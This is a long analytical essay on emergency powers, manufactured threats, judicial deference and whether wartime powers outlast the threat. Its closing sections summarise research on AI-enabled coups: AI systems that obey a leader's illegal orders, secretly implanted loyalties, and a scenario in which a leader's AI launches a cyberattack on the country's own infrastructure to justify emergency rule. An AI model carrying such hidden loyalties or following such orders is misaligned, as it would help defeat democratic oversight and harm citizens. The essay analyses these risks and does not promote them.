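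The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. Roberts and two others wanted to apply it, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, argued that the doctrine should not apply to a foreign affairs statute, because Congress may delegate more power to the president in that area than in domestic matters.

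The ruling decided only what the statute allows and left open whether drugs or a trade deficit amounted to an emergency. Trump ended many of the tariffs but kept using IEEPA to deny small parcels their exemption from duty. He also announced new tariffs under a 1974 trade law, which allows rates of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with a "balance-of-payments" deficit. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government had earlier told a court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits.

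#### The Alien Enemies Act

Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act in July 1798, the same month as the Sedition Act, but without an expiry date. Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In March 2025 Trump applied it to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. His proclamation said the gang was closely tied to Venezuela's government and was carrying out a predatory incursion into the United States. The law professor Vladeck writes in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* that the administration's own intelligence agencies rejected the proclamation's factual basis.

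The government flew more than a hundred Venezuelans out of the country under the Act, and did not turn the planes around when a judge ordered it to stop. In April 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to lift the judge's order, because it thought detainees had to sue individually where the government was holding them. But all nine justices agreed that courts could review the removals. Later that month the Court barred the government from using the Act to remove detainees from one Texas district. In May it ruled that detainees must have notice and a reasonable chance to challenge their removal.

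No appeals court ruling still stands on whether the proclamation itself was lawful. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the government in September 2025, but the full court set that ruling aside. La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in August 2026 because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under other immigration laws. Vladeck sees this as a defeat for the government, because there is no public sign that anyone has been removed under the Act since the flights of March 2025. But a future president could still make the same argument, with no binding appeals court decision against it.

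#### Troops in American cities

In June 2025 Trump took control of 4,000 California National Guard soldiers and sent them to Los Angeles, where people were protesting against immigration raids. The administration said the protests were violent and that it needed to protect federal staff and buildings. It relied on a less familiar statute instead of the Insurrection Act. That statute covers rebellion and cases where the president cannot enforce the law with "regular forces".

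The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, at first let the deployment continue. It held that judges owed the president "a great level of deference" (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, 2026). Another panel applied the same standard to a deployment in Portland, relying partly on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false. In December 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against a deployment in Illinois. It interpreted the phrase "regular forces" in the law to mean the army, so the president could call on the National Guard only when the army was not enough.

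In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that the Los Angeles deployment had also been unlawful. It held that the claim of a rebellion was outside the "range of honest judgment", because nothing in the city resembled an armed, organised uprising against the government as a whole. Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the dissenting judge thought the panel should not have ruled, because the administration wanted to drop its appeal.

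The Insurrection Act gives a president broader powers. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) calls it vague but "not a blank check". When *Time* magazine asked Trump whether he might use the Act or declare an emergency around the 2026 midterm elections, he refused to commit, according to *Trump advierte que podría recurrir a la Ley de Insurrección* (La Opinión, 2026). As of early October he had threatened to use it several times but had not done so, and no president had used it since 1992. *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai, 2026) argues from the Act's drafting history that it substantially limits the president. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the current patchwork of laws with a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

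### Why courts defer, and when they don't

Judges have some good reasons to leave security decisions to the government. They can't collect intelligence, they see only the evidence the two sides bring them, and if they wrongly block a measure, people may die. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges are unlikely to improve on the government's judgment in an emergency and so should usually defer to it.

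This argument is weakest when the government misleads the court, and a court that defers completely gives a leader no reason to be accurate. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the military's exclusion of people of Japanese ancestry from much of the West Coast. In 2011 the Justice Department acknowledged that its lawyers had kept from the Court a naval intelligence report that contradicted the claim that Japanese Americans as a group were dangerous. The mistaken figures in the Portland case are a smaller example of the same problem.

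Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in *Korematsu*, warned that approving the wartime removal of Japanese Americans would leave a principle lying around "like a loaded weapon" for any later government that claimed an urgent need. He thought the courts should neither approve the policy nor stop the army from carrying it out. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) points out that he never worked out how the courts could do this. Under his approach, people would remain in detention, though later governments wouldn't get a precedent.

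Judges have also deferred when the leader's own position was at stake. In June 1975 an Indian court annulled the election of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, for campaign violations. Two weeks later her government declared an emergency on grounds of "internal disturbance". She said opposition leaders were urging the police and army to disobey orders. In 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that people detained during the emergency could not challenge their detention in court, even if it was illegal. Voters removed Gandhi in 1977, and the new parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a constitutional ground for declaring an emergency.

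American courts have sometimes stopped a president during a conflict. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. But the Court's best-known statement that the Constitution applies equally in war and peace came in *Ex parte Milligan* in 1866, after the Civil War was over.

In the cases of 2025 and 2026, judges mostly avoided deciding whether a danger was real. They ruled instead on what a word in a statute meant or what hearing a detainee should have, which they could do without intelligence reports. The ruling that Los Angeles was not in rebellion did assess the danger, but it came 16 months after the deployment began and 10 months after federalised troops were ordered to leave the city. The tariffs lasted about a year before the Supreme Court rejected them.

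How far courts defer to the president also depends on how much power Congress has given him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Sweeps All of the (Other) Immigration Cases at SCOTUS* (2026) notes that by late June the government had won every immigration case the Supreme Court had decided that term, and that Congress had expressly authorised much of what it did. In one of those cases, the statute barred most challenges. According to *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* (Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), Harold Koh, a legal scholar who worked in the Obama administration, blames all three branches for the growth of presidential power. He thinks a constant sense of threat encourages presidents to take over the response, a polarised Congress to let them, and courts to defer.

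### Whether emergencies weaken democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. Both figures are increases relative to the normal risk. If that risk were 4% a year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

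It is harder to tell whether emergencies damage a democracy or result from damage already done. The 2019 version compares an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it sicker. Leaders who already want to dismantle the checks on their power may declare more emergencies.

That alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose that in 100 out of 1,000 years of democratic government, the leader wants to remove the checks. An emergency is in force in half of those 100 years and in a tenth of the other 900. Democracy erodes in 12% of the first group's years and 3% of the second's, whether or not there is an emergency. On average, erosion will then occur in 6.2% of the 140 emergency years and 3.5% of the 860 normal years. The risk looks 76% higher under an emergency, even though emergencies don't cause any of the erosion in this example.

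In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compares types of emergency in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over man-made dangers were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. Governments can't choose when an earthquake happens, so this suggests that a leader's purpose matters more than the declaration itself. But the difference could have other causes, since unrest and terrorism can damage a democracy directly, and it is easier to tell when a flood has ended than when a terrorist threat has. Peltz also found less abuse where courts, opposition parties and the design of the emergency rules constrained the government.

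Emergency powers might also give leaders a reason to want a conflict. Rooney's thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, examines the emergency provisions of democracies since 1816 and concludes that stronger powers encourage leaders to provoke conflicts abroad. To separate cause from effect, it predicts the strength of a country's emergency powers from how specific its constitution is. This works only if a constitution's specificity doesn't affect the risk of conflict in some other way, which is hard to verify. If the result holds, emergency powers give even popular leaders a motive for conflict that most studies of diversionary war leave out.

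Leaders can also badly damage a democracy without declaring an emergency. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks terrorism is less likely to weaken a democracy through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state or of populist politics. In an interview with Gultasli, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, he names partisan redrawing of electoral districts and the president's wider power to dismiss officials as the main current examples of democratic backsliding in the United States. Neither depends on an emergency.

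### Which rules help

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World*, studied 48 mostly autocratic states from 1970 to 2014. Governments declared more emergencies where the constitution made doing so politically easy, for example by not requiring anyone else's consent. So written rules seem to affect even governments with little respect for law, although the pattern may also arise because countries whose leaders expect to use emergencies write looser rules.

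Giving governments more emergency powers doesn't appear to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found that natural disasters killed more people, for a given number affected, where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. This was true whether or not the government declared an emergency, so the powers may not fully explain the deaths. The constitution may partly reflect something else, such as how a country's rulers treat their citizens. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a government needs to censor newspapers or dissolve parliament to deal with a natural disaster.

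Another possible rule, which Albert and Roznai examine in *Emergency Unamendability*, would forbid changes to the constitution during an emergency. It would have barred the Enabling Act while the decree of 28 February was in force. The disadvantage is that a country might discover during a crisis that its constitution prevents a sensible response.

#### Ackerman's escalating majorities

The most discussed proposal concerns how emergencies end. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman suggested that the president could act alone for a week or two after a major terrorist attack. The emergency would then lapse unless Congress approved it, and each extension of about two months would need a larger majority than the last. In a legislature with 300 seats it would work like this:

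| Vote | Share required | Votes needed | Members who can end it by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | More than half | 151 | 150 |
| First extension | 60% | 180 | 121 |
| Second extension | 70% | 210 | 91 |
| Every later extension | 80% | 240 | 61 |

A government with 200 of the 300 seats could keep an emergency going by itself for about four and a half months. It would then need 10 opposition votes, and 40 two months later. A new attack might persuade that many opponents to vote for an extension, but a leader using the emergency against them could hardly expect their support. Like Madison's rule for declaring war, this rule works without proof of the leader's motive.

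The National Emergencies Act puts the burden on Congress to end an emergency, which takes a two-thirds vote if the president objects. Requiring a simple majority to renew an emergency each year may not be a much stronger check. In Israel, where parliament can renew the state of emergency annually, renewal has become routine, according to *Permanent Emergency*.

The rule should count empty seats as votes against. The Enabling Act had the support of 83% of the members present because so many opponents were in prison or in hiding, and that would have met even Ackerman's highest requirement. Measured against all 647 seats, its support was only 69%, which would not have been enough for a second extension.

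But Ackerman's rule can penalise a country in real danger. Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and its parliament votes on renewal about every 90 days. Most of the votes in 2024 and 2025 fell short of the 360 (80% of 450 seats) that the rule would require, partly because about 50 seats were empty. Ackerman designed the rule for terrorist attacks rather than invasions, but a government would have a strong incentive to call an attack a war to escape the limit. A minority of 61 out of 300 legislators could also block the renewal of necessary emergency powers until it got concessions on something else.

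Tribe and Gudridge object, more basically, that Ackerman leaves the powers themselves vague. He mostly discusses detaining suspects without trial, with time limits, a ban on torture and compensation for the innocent, but elsewhere he seems to allow many other measures. They also doubt that a country should suspend large parts of its ordinary constitutional law, since that law already contains a long record of how courts have handled past dangers. And Ackerman's rule would probably be an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal by a simple majority if the president agreed.

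Supporters of a strong executive say that real emergencies require speed and discretion. This is a good reason to let a president act alone on the first night, as Ackerman would, but a weaker reason to let the president renew the emergency alone ten months later, when the legislature has had time to meet and hear evidence. Legislatures can also act fast when they have to, as South Korea's did when it voted against martial law within hours of its declaration.

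Discretion is harder to limit, because nobody can list in advance every measure that a new danger might require. A legislature can give a president broad powers for two weeks and narrower ones after that, once it knows more about the danger. The president would then have the most freedom when the facts are least clear and a manufactured threat is hardest to detect, so the measures allowed in those two weeks should be ones that a court or legislature can later undo. A government can release detainees and refund tariffs, but it can't easily rerun an election held while its opponents were in prison.

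## Whether wartime powers outlast the threat

After a war, the leader may stay in office, the office may keep powers it gained during the fighting, and the state may remain larger than before. Any of these can happen without the others, though people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, British voters removed Winston Churchill from office. The Labour government that replaced him extended many wartime economic controls for five years, nationalised the coal mines and the railways, and ran a larger state than Britain had before the war.

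### What counts as a ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described the growth of the US federal government as a ratchet, a mechanism that turns in only one direction. He argued that the government expanded in each world war and in the Great Depression, then shrank, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. Comparing its size before and after a crisis would overstate the lasting effect, because a government that was already growing would have been larger a few years later anyway.

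Higgs also distinguished the size of government, measured by spending and staff numbers, from its scope, the range of decisions that officials may make for everyone else. Changes in scope appear in statutes and court rulings. A government can dismiss most of its wartime staff and still keep the legal power to do the same things again.

Official American figures for the Second World War give different answers depending on the measure:

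| Measure | 1940 | 1945 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending as a share of the economy | 10% | 41% | 11% |
| Armed forces | 0.5 million | 12.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Federal civilian staff | 1.0 million | 3.8 million | 2.1 million |
| Income tax returns on which someone owed tax | 7 million | 43 million | 36 million |

US government spending is weak evidence for the ratchet, because its share of the economy had almost returned to the pre-war level by 1948. Staff numbers are better evidence because they had doubled, but the war accounts for less than half of that increase if the growth of the 1930s would have continued without it. Staff grew from 0.6 million to 1.0 million during that decade, and at that rate would have reached about 1.6 million by 1948. The 1930s were themselves a crisis, however, and measuring against a calmer decade would attribute more of the increase to the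 war. Most of the additional staff also worked for the military, at a time when the United States faced a new rival in the Soviet Union.

The tax figures are the best evidence in the table. Before the war, most workers paid no federal income tax. Congress extended the tax to them and, from 1943, required employers to deduct it from wages. Both changes remained in place after the war. Food rationing and most price controls, which had intruded far more on daily life, ended within two years of victory.

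A large war changes so much that a critic can always find some change that lasted. A fair test of the ratchet claim, that wartime powers outlast the threat, therefore has to name the measure in advance. The claim fails if the measure returns to its earlier path, or if whatever remains is a response to a danger that still exists. For statutes and precedents, it fails if legislators repeal the law or later judges abandon the ruling. The results from the First World War were mixed. In 1920 Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918, which had punished disloyal speech, but it kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use.

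### How courts could let power accumulate

If power does ratchet upwards, something must stop people from taking it back. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) proposes a mechanism that works even when the court is honest, independent and far-sighted.

In their model, an executive's authority over a policy area ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In each period, a danger of random size appears, and the executive and the court both see how large it is. The executive then claims some amount of authority. If the court upholds the claim, every later executive has that authority too. If the court rejects it, authority stays at its previous level for good. The court has its own view of how much authority is right in normal times, and wants the executive to have more when the danger is greater.

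In the baseline model, such a court never rejects the executive's claims, even when they exceed the level of authority the court prefers. A rejection would also limit every future executive in every future war, including a war so bad that the court would want the executive to have complete authority. Accepting a very small increase does the court almost no harm today, and it can still reject the next one. But it then faces the same choice and reasons the same way. The executive knows this and claims only what the court will accept, so authority creeps towards 1.

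The court slows this down. Suppose it thinks 0.3 is the right level in normal times and gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before. Under the model's formula, an executive who starts with no authority can obtain complete authority at once only in a crisis that raises the court's preferred level by at least 2. That figure exceeds the whole scale because the court must weigh a passing emergency against a permanent grant. An executive who already has 0.6 needs a crisis that raises the preferred level by at least 5, since 0.6 is enough to deal with most dangers. An executive who starts with less authority can therefore end up with more.

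The model predicts that executives receive more power in larger crises, which fits earlier research on American courts in wartime. It also predicts that executives gain power faster in countries where circumstances are more volatile. Less obviously, it predicts that judges become stricter when they expect a more deferential successor, because they foresee how much power that successor will grant.

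Howell and colleagues' model suggests how a leader could benefit from manufacturing a threat, though they didn't write about that case. If a leader could make a danger look larger to the court than it was, the court would accept a larger claim of authority. That authority would remain after people discovered the exaggeration.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. With the same 90% weighting, it holds only if the court believes there is at least a small chance of a crisis that would raise its preferred level of authority by more than 10. Without such extreme crises, the executive is guaranteed only a lower level of authority, though it could still gain complete authority. If rejecting a claim rules out only claims of the same size or larger, the court still always accepts some increase, but Howell and colleagues could not prove that authority always becomes complete. The model also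 leaves out Congress and public opinion. The earlier abstract described the accumulation of authority as persistent, while the abstract of the version published in 2023, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's *Executive absolutism*, describes it as "often persistent".

Real precedents are less permanent than the model's. It took the Supreme Court until 2018 to declare that *Korematsu*, its 1944 ruling on the exclusion of Japanese Americans, was gravely wrong the day it was decided. *Holmes on Emergencies* describes a cycle in which courts first defer to a government's claim of emergency and later reassert themselves. Rejections aren't permanent either. After losing the tariff case in February 2026, President Trump announced new tariffs under a different law. His loss also doesn't fit the model, in which the executive knows what the court will accept and never asks for more.

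### Threatened democracies

The model covers what an office is allowed to do while elections and courts continue. In some countries the danger is greater, because the leader may use a threat to get rid of the institutions that could remove him.

Gibler (2010) argues in *Outside-In* that when a neighbour threatens a country's own territory, opposition politicians have strong reasons to support the leader, even in countries that aren't democracies. The leader then uses the calm at home to leave fewer veto points, which are institutions such as a second chamber or a constitutional court that can block a change of policy. Gibler found that other kinds of international conflict don't have the same effect. This fits the finding that militarised disputes don't, on average, make leaders more popular.

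For wartime powers to become permanent, the threat also has to last. Gibler (2012) argues in *Territorial threats and domestic institutions* that an opposition muted by years of external conflict can't stop the leader from making greater executive power permanent, while the leader controls a growing army that can suppress dissent. Gibler and Miller (2014) add in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war* that the public usually pays for that army willingly because it wants security. A frightened public may ask for much less in return than the resistant taxpayers Tilly's rulers had to bargain with.

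Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, estimated the level of threat facing every democracy with a land neighbour from 1946 to 2016. They found that democracy failed at higher rates where the threat was high, even after accounting for other common causes of failure. Because this "latent" threat can exist without a war or even a crisis, leaders probably didn't invent most of it, though they could exaggerate an existing border dispute.

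Democracy fails more often in countries with dangerous neighbours, but failure is far from certain. South Korea became a democracy in 1987 with a hostile army across its northern border, and its parliament and courts defeated Yoon's attempt at martial law. Countries with dangerous neighbours may also have other weaknesses that a statistical study can't fully measure, such as borders that cut across ethnic groups.

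A democracy's age seems to be one of the most important influences on how well it withstands a threat. Crawford and Lutz (2025), in *Long War & the Erosion of Democratic Culture*, report that Masterson (2023), in *International threat and democratic breakdown in new democracies*, found that the threat of war substantially raises the chance that a young democracy will collapse. Threats increase public support for authoritarian rule in old democracies too, but that support tends to shrink once the threat passes, and older democracies have institutions that can hold out until then. Masterson thinks the most dangerous threats are the ones that let a leader claim there are spies or saboteurs at home, because the leader can then treat resistance as the work of the enemy.

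The historical odds of collapse are very low for a mature democracy such as the United States. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimated a risk far lower than in any democracy that has failed. Such estimates are reliable only if the future resembles the past. They also measure just the risk that democracy ends, though a president could gain a great deal of power without coming close to ending it.

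### Twenty years of war

Masterson's reassuring result for old democracies depends on the threat passing. In an essay for a 2025 issue of the journal *Dædalus* on American wars and American democracy, Crawford and Lutz ask what happens when a threat persists. They treat September 2001 to September 2021 as a period of permanent war and mobilisation.

Crawford and Lutz argue that democracy rests on habits as well as institutions. People have to listen to opponents, trust them to some extent, and accept that nobody may settle a dispute by force. Long wars keep people afraid, and frightened people stereotype outsiders, ignore information that doesn't fit, and look for a strong protector. They then accept more military spending and more central power, which makes the next war easier to start. Crawford and Lutz also think these wars raised the status of an aggressive kind of masculinity that treats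 compromise as weakness.

The best evidence for the early part of this argument comes from research by Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay. People with authoritarian attitudes already favour harsh policies in normal times, so a grave threat hardly changes their views. More moderate people become more likely to support warrantless wiretaps or torture when they feel threatened.

There is much less evidence that the change lasts. In Pew Research Center polls, 55% of Americans said soon after the September 11 attacks that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011 only 40% said so, although American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Americans did become angrier and more divided in the twenty years after the attacks, but Crawford and Lutz acknowledge that this has many causes.

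Crawford and Lutz also disagree with Stephen Rockwell, another contributor to the same issue. Rockwell argues that between 1776 and 1900 the American state raised money, coerced people and controlled territory without the fatal blows to liberty that Madison had predicted for a country continually at war. Crawford and Lutz reply that the state drove Native Americans off their land, which was profoundly undemocratic. Both points can be true, because many citizens kept their freedoms during the wars that took other people's away. A study of citizens alone would therefore find no ratchet.

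*It Can Happen Here* (Evangelista, 2025) gives the more concrete example of a power that outlasted its threat. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 because of the September 11 attacks, and with it the agency now called Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq have wound down, but President Trump uses ICE as his main instrument for mass deportations. In July 2025 Congress gave the department an additional $170.7 billion, including $74.8 billion for ICE. The $45 billion for new detention centres alone is comparable to the budget of the whole federal prison system.

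This shows that an organisation can outlast the purpose legislators created it for, but not that the post-2001 wars caused the deportations. Trump had campaigned on immigration, and a new Congress voted for the money more than twenty years after the attacks. The administration says it is enforcing the law and protecting the country from what it calls an invasion. Without ICE, the administration would presumably have expanded some other agency, though probably more slowly.

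### The case against the ratchet

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who favour judicial deference in emergencies, are the best-known critics of the ratchet. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003), they defended relaxing constitutional rules during an emergency. That view is hard to hold if the rules never tighten again, so they questioned whether the concept of a ratchet is clear, whether any institution produces the effect, whether people really get used to having less freedom, and whether a ratchet would be bad.

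It isn't obvious why voters and legislators who can grant a power when they are afraid can't withdraw it when they are calm. Critics of emergency powers often list powers that lasted without explaining why they did. Howell and colleagues later supplied one possible mechanism. Another is that a new agency has staff, contractors and supporters in Congress who will fight to keep it, while the people who would benefit from closing it are scattered and barely notice it. Peacetime programmes survive for the same reason, though, so this may be true of government generally, not only in wartime.

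Some powers may be worth keeping after a crisis, because an attack can reveal risks that people had missed. Posner and Vermeule (2004) point out that the September 11 hijackings disproved an assumption behind airline security, that no hijacker would be both willing to die and able to fly the plane. Support for stricter measures may then come from a sensible reassessment of the risk rather than from panic. Reinforced cockpit doors have outlasted the emergency, and hardly anyone wants them removed. A power that outlasts a crisis is evidence of a harmful ratchet only if people with today's knowledge wouldn't have wanted it in calm conditions.

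The history of American civil liberties is perhaps the strongest argument that wartime powers do not outlast the threat. The United States has fought many wars since 1798, yet government critics have far more legal protection today than they did under the Sedition Acts of 1798 and 1918. That could hardly have happened if each war had permanently reduced freedom of speech. But presidential power over war and security could still have grown permanently, because courts can protect a newspaper that criticises a bombing campaign while letting the president order the bombing without asking Congress.

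In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule argue that democratic failure is no more likely in emergencies than in normal times. They use "democratic failure" to mean that ordinary politics fails to protect people such as minorities, not that a democracy collapses, so their claim doesn't directly contradict Lührmann and Rooney's finding that democracies erode more often during states of emergency. But the claim is hard to accept in the case of the Japanese Americans the government detained in 1942, or the roughly five thousand people, mostly from Muslim countries, it detained after September 11.

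#### Rights that people gained through war

Wars have also extended democracy. Britain's electorate rose from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to most women over 30. That year, President Woodrow Wilson urged the Senate to approve votes for American women as a war measure. In 1971, while young men were fighting in Vietnam, the United States lowered the voting age to 18. Crawford and Lutz accept that armies' need for recruits has expanded rights, and mention that the forces opened to African Americans in the Civil War and the Second World War.

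These changes didn't require war, as women in New Zealand had been voting since 1893. Some gains were also reversed, as when Southern states took the vote away from most black men within a few decades of the Civil War. But the gains are a real counterweight, and they depended on governments needing many people. The share of American adults who have served in the military fell from 18% in 1980 to 6% by 2025. A government that fights with volunteers, contractors and borrowed money needs to offer people less in exchange for sacrifice, and one that fights with machines would need to offer even less.

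#### Powers that governments gave back

Backlash can also reduce executive power after a war. Krebs (2009), in *In the Shadow of War*, describes how Congress reacted to Vietnam by trying to limit the president's powers over war and the budget, rein in the intelligence agencies and protect citizens' privacy. He also notes that few political scientists had studied the long-run effects of conflict on liberal democracy. Kier and Krebs (2012), in the *Introduction* to their book *In War's Wake*, conclude that those effects are varied and often contradictory.

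Britain took longer to give up one of its wartime powers. Parliament introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, and Labour kept them after the war. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. Churchill returned to office in 1951, and his government abolished the cards in 1952, seven years after the war ended.

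### What lasts in mature democracies

| War | The leader | Powers of the office | Size of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, United States | Wilson's party lost in 1920 | Sedition Act repealed, Espionage Act kept | Larger, with heavy war debts |
| Second World War, Britain | Churchill lost in 1945 | Detention without trial ended, economic controls extended | Larger |
| Vietnam, United States | Lyndon Johnson did not seek another term | Congress limited war powers and surveillance | Smaller military |
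| After 2001, United States | George W. Bush won in 2004, his party lost in 2008 | Some surveillance powers lapsed, others stayed | New security department |

Wars rarely keep a leader in power for long in a mature democracy. George W. Bush won a second term while his wars continued, but the Constitution barred a third, and the opposing party took office in 2009. This agrees with Goemans's finding that the outcome of a conflict hardly affects a leader's risk of losing office by regular means.

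There is good evidence that states stayed larger after the world wars, especially in taxation, and weaker evidence that they did after smaller conflicts. A larger state is also the outcome that least resembles a seizure of power. Britain's post-war government, for example, spent much of its money on pensions and a health service that voters had asked for.

Most of the evidence that wartime powers outlast the threat concerns the powers of a leader's office. Presidents and prime ministers usually give up the harshest measures against their own citizens, often after several years, but they tend to keep some of their powers over surveillance, foreign policy and the use of force. Many of the surveillance provisions in the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act have expired, for example, but Congress extended others. In the week after the September 11 attacks, Congress also granted President George W. Bush the authority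 to fight terrorist groups, and his first three successors, from both parties, all used it.

A leader who creates or exaggerates a threat to gain power therefore can't be sure who will hold that power next. It may be an opponent, which ought to make leaders cautious. Howell and colleagues tested this in a version of their model in which two rivals alternate in office and each suffers when the other uses the authority. They found that fear of the rival can stop leaders from accumulating power only if incumbents are considerably more likely to lose office than to keep it, but American incumbents usually win.

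## What advanced AI changes at each step

A leader who stages an attack, arrests opponents or closes a parliament needs other people to do most of the work, and some of them may refuse, stall or talk. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev but failed, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. South Korea's Constitutional Court said parliament was able to vote down martial law in 2024 because citizens resisted and soldiers and police made only half-hearted efforts. People are an unreliable check, and German police did carry out the arrests of 1933, but a leader can't know in advance how many will obey.

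Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy.

Replacing officials with AI systems that always obey leaves fewer people who might refuse an illegal order or warn someone about it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an order depends on 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of doing either. The chance that all 20 go along is 12%. If AI systems take over 15 of the posts, it rises to 59%. Real officials don't decide independently. Each watches what the others do, so one early refusal or surrender may lead many others to do the same.

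### Three ways to do without people

Davidson and his co-authors think a leader could get round human reluctance through open loyalty, hidden loyalty or exclusive access.

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person. A head of state is often also commander-in-chief, so a demand that military robots obey the head of state would sound reasonable. The robots' designers would have to decide what the robots do when those orders conflict with the law. If the designers leave this vague, the robots may follow an illegal order.

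An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the people most likely to create such systems. Researchers have already trained models to conceal simple goals, but in April 2025 Forethought thought that anyone would find it hard to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without being noticed. It expects this to become easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will be watching.

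With exclusive access, a few people would have much better AI than everyone else and would use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. They would not need robots in the army or the civil service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about AI that companies use only internally. It warns that a company could accumulate power without outsiders noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions.

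A mild form of unequal access already exists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside use the model, and later gave government partners access for defensive work. Forethought recommends roughly this approach because it lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. But it also meant that, for a time, only the company and its chosen partners had this capability.

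### What a crisis adds

Forethought's study says relatively little about manufactured threats, but notes that people scrutinise new systems less in a crisis. War, or fear of war, could lead an army to deploy robots before anyone has tested whom they obey. A pandemic or natural disaster might let a president install AI throughout the government under emergency powers.

Advanced AI gives a leader another reason to want a threat. A government that has dismissed half its staff and rebuilt its work around AI during an emergency can't easily reverse that when the emergency ends, whereas emergency laws can expire and courts can strike them down.

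One of the study's illustrative scenarios is an executive coup. A head of state centralises AI development in a new agency, citing national security, and becomes the only person with full access to its best systems. His party wins landslides with AI-designed messages. He uses AI to watch the population and pick opponents to prosecute. Then his systems carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, the government blames a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, and nobody can stop him.

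The cyberattack would be a fabricated threat, like the explosion at Mukden in 1931. But by that point in the story the leader hardly needs one, because he already has huge majorities, weak opponents and a compliant government. A threat would be more useful at the beginning, when he still has to persuade legislators, generals and engineers to put all AI development under his control. If Forethought is right about where the technology leads, AI may make manufactured threats more valuable for a while and then less so, because a ruler who doesn't need people's cooperation has less reason to frighten them.

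### Faking an attack

The SS needed a team of men and a dead body to stage a fake attack at Gleiwitz in 1939. One person with a video generator can now produce footage of an attack that never happened. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that the three most popular fake videos together had more than 100 million views. Many people who spread such videos wanted attention or wanted to support their side. There is no proven case of a head of government using AI-made footage to justify a war or an emergency.

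A fake video is also a poor pretext by itself, because residents, journalists and satellite images can show within days that a supposedly bombed building is still standing. But a government can issue an emergency decree the same night, so a forgery might only have to be believed for a few hours.

When forgeries are easy to make, leaders can also dismiss real evidence more easily. In experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno with more than 15,000 American adults, politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when the evidence against them was a written report, but not when it was a video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so false denials may now work better against video than they did then. A leader could easily claim that notes like those on the South Korean general's phone were forged, although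 prosecutors can show where they found a phone and who has handled it since.

#### Who carried out a cyberattack

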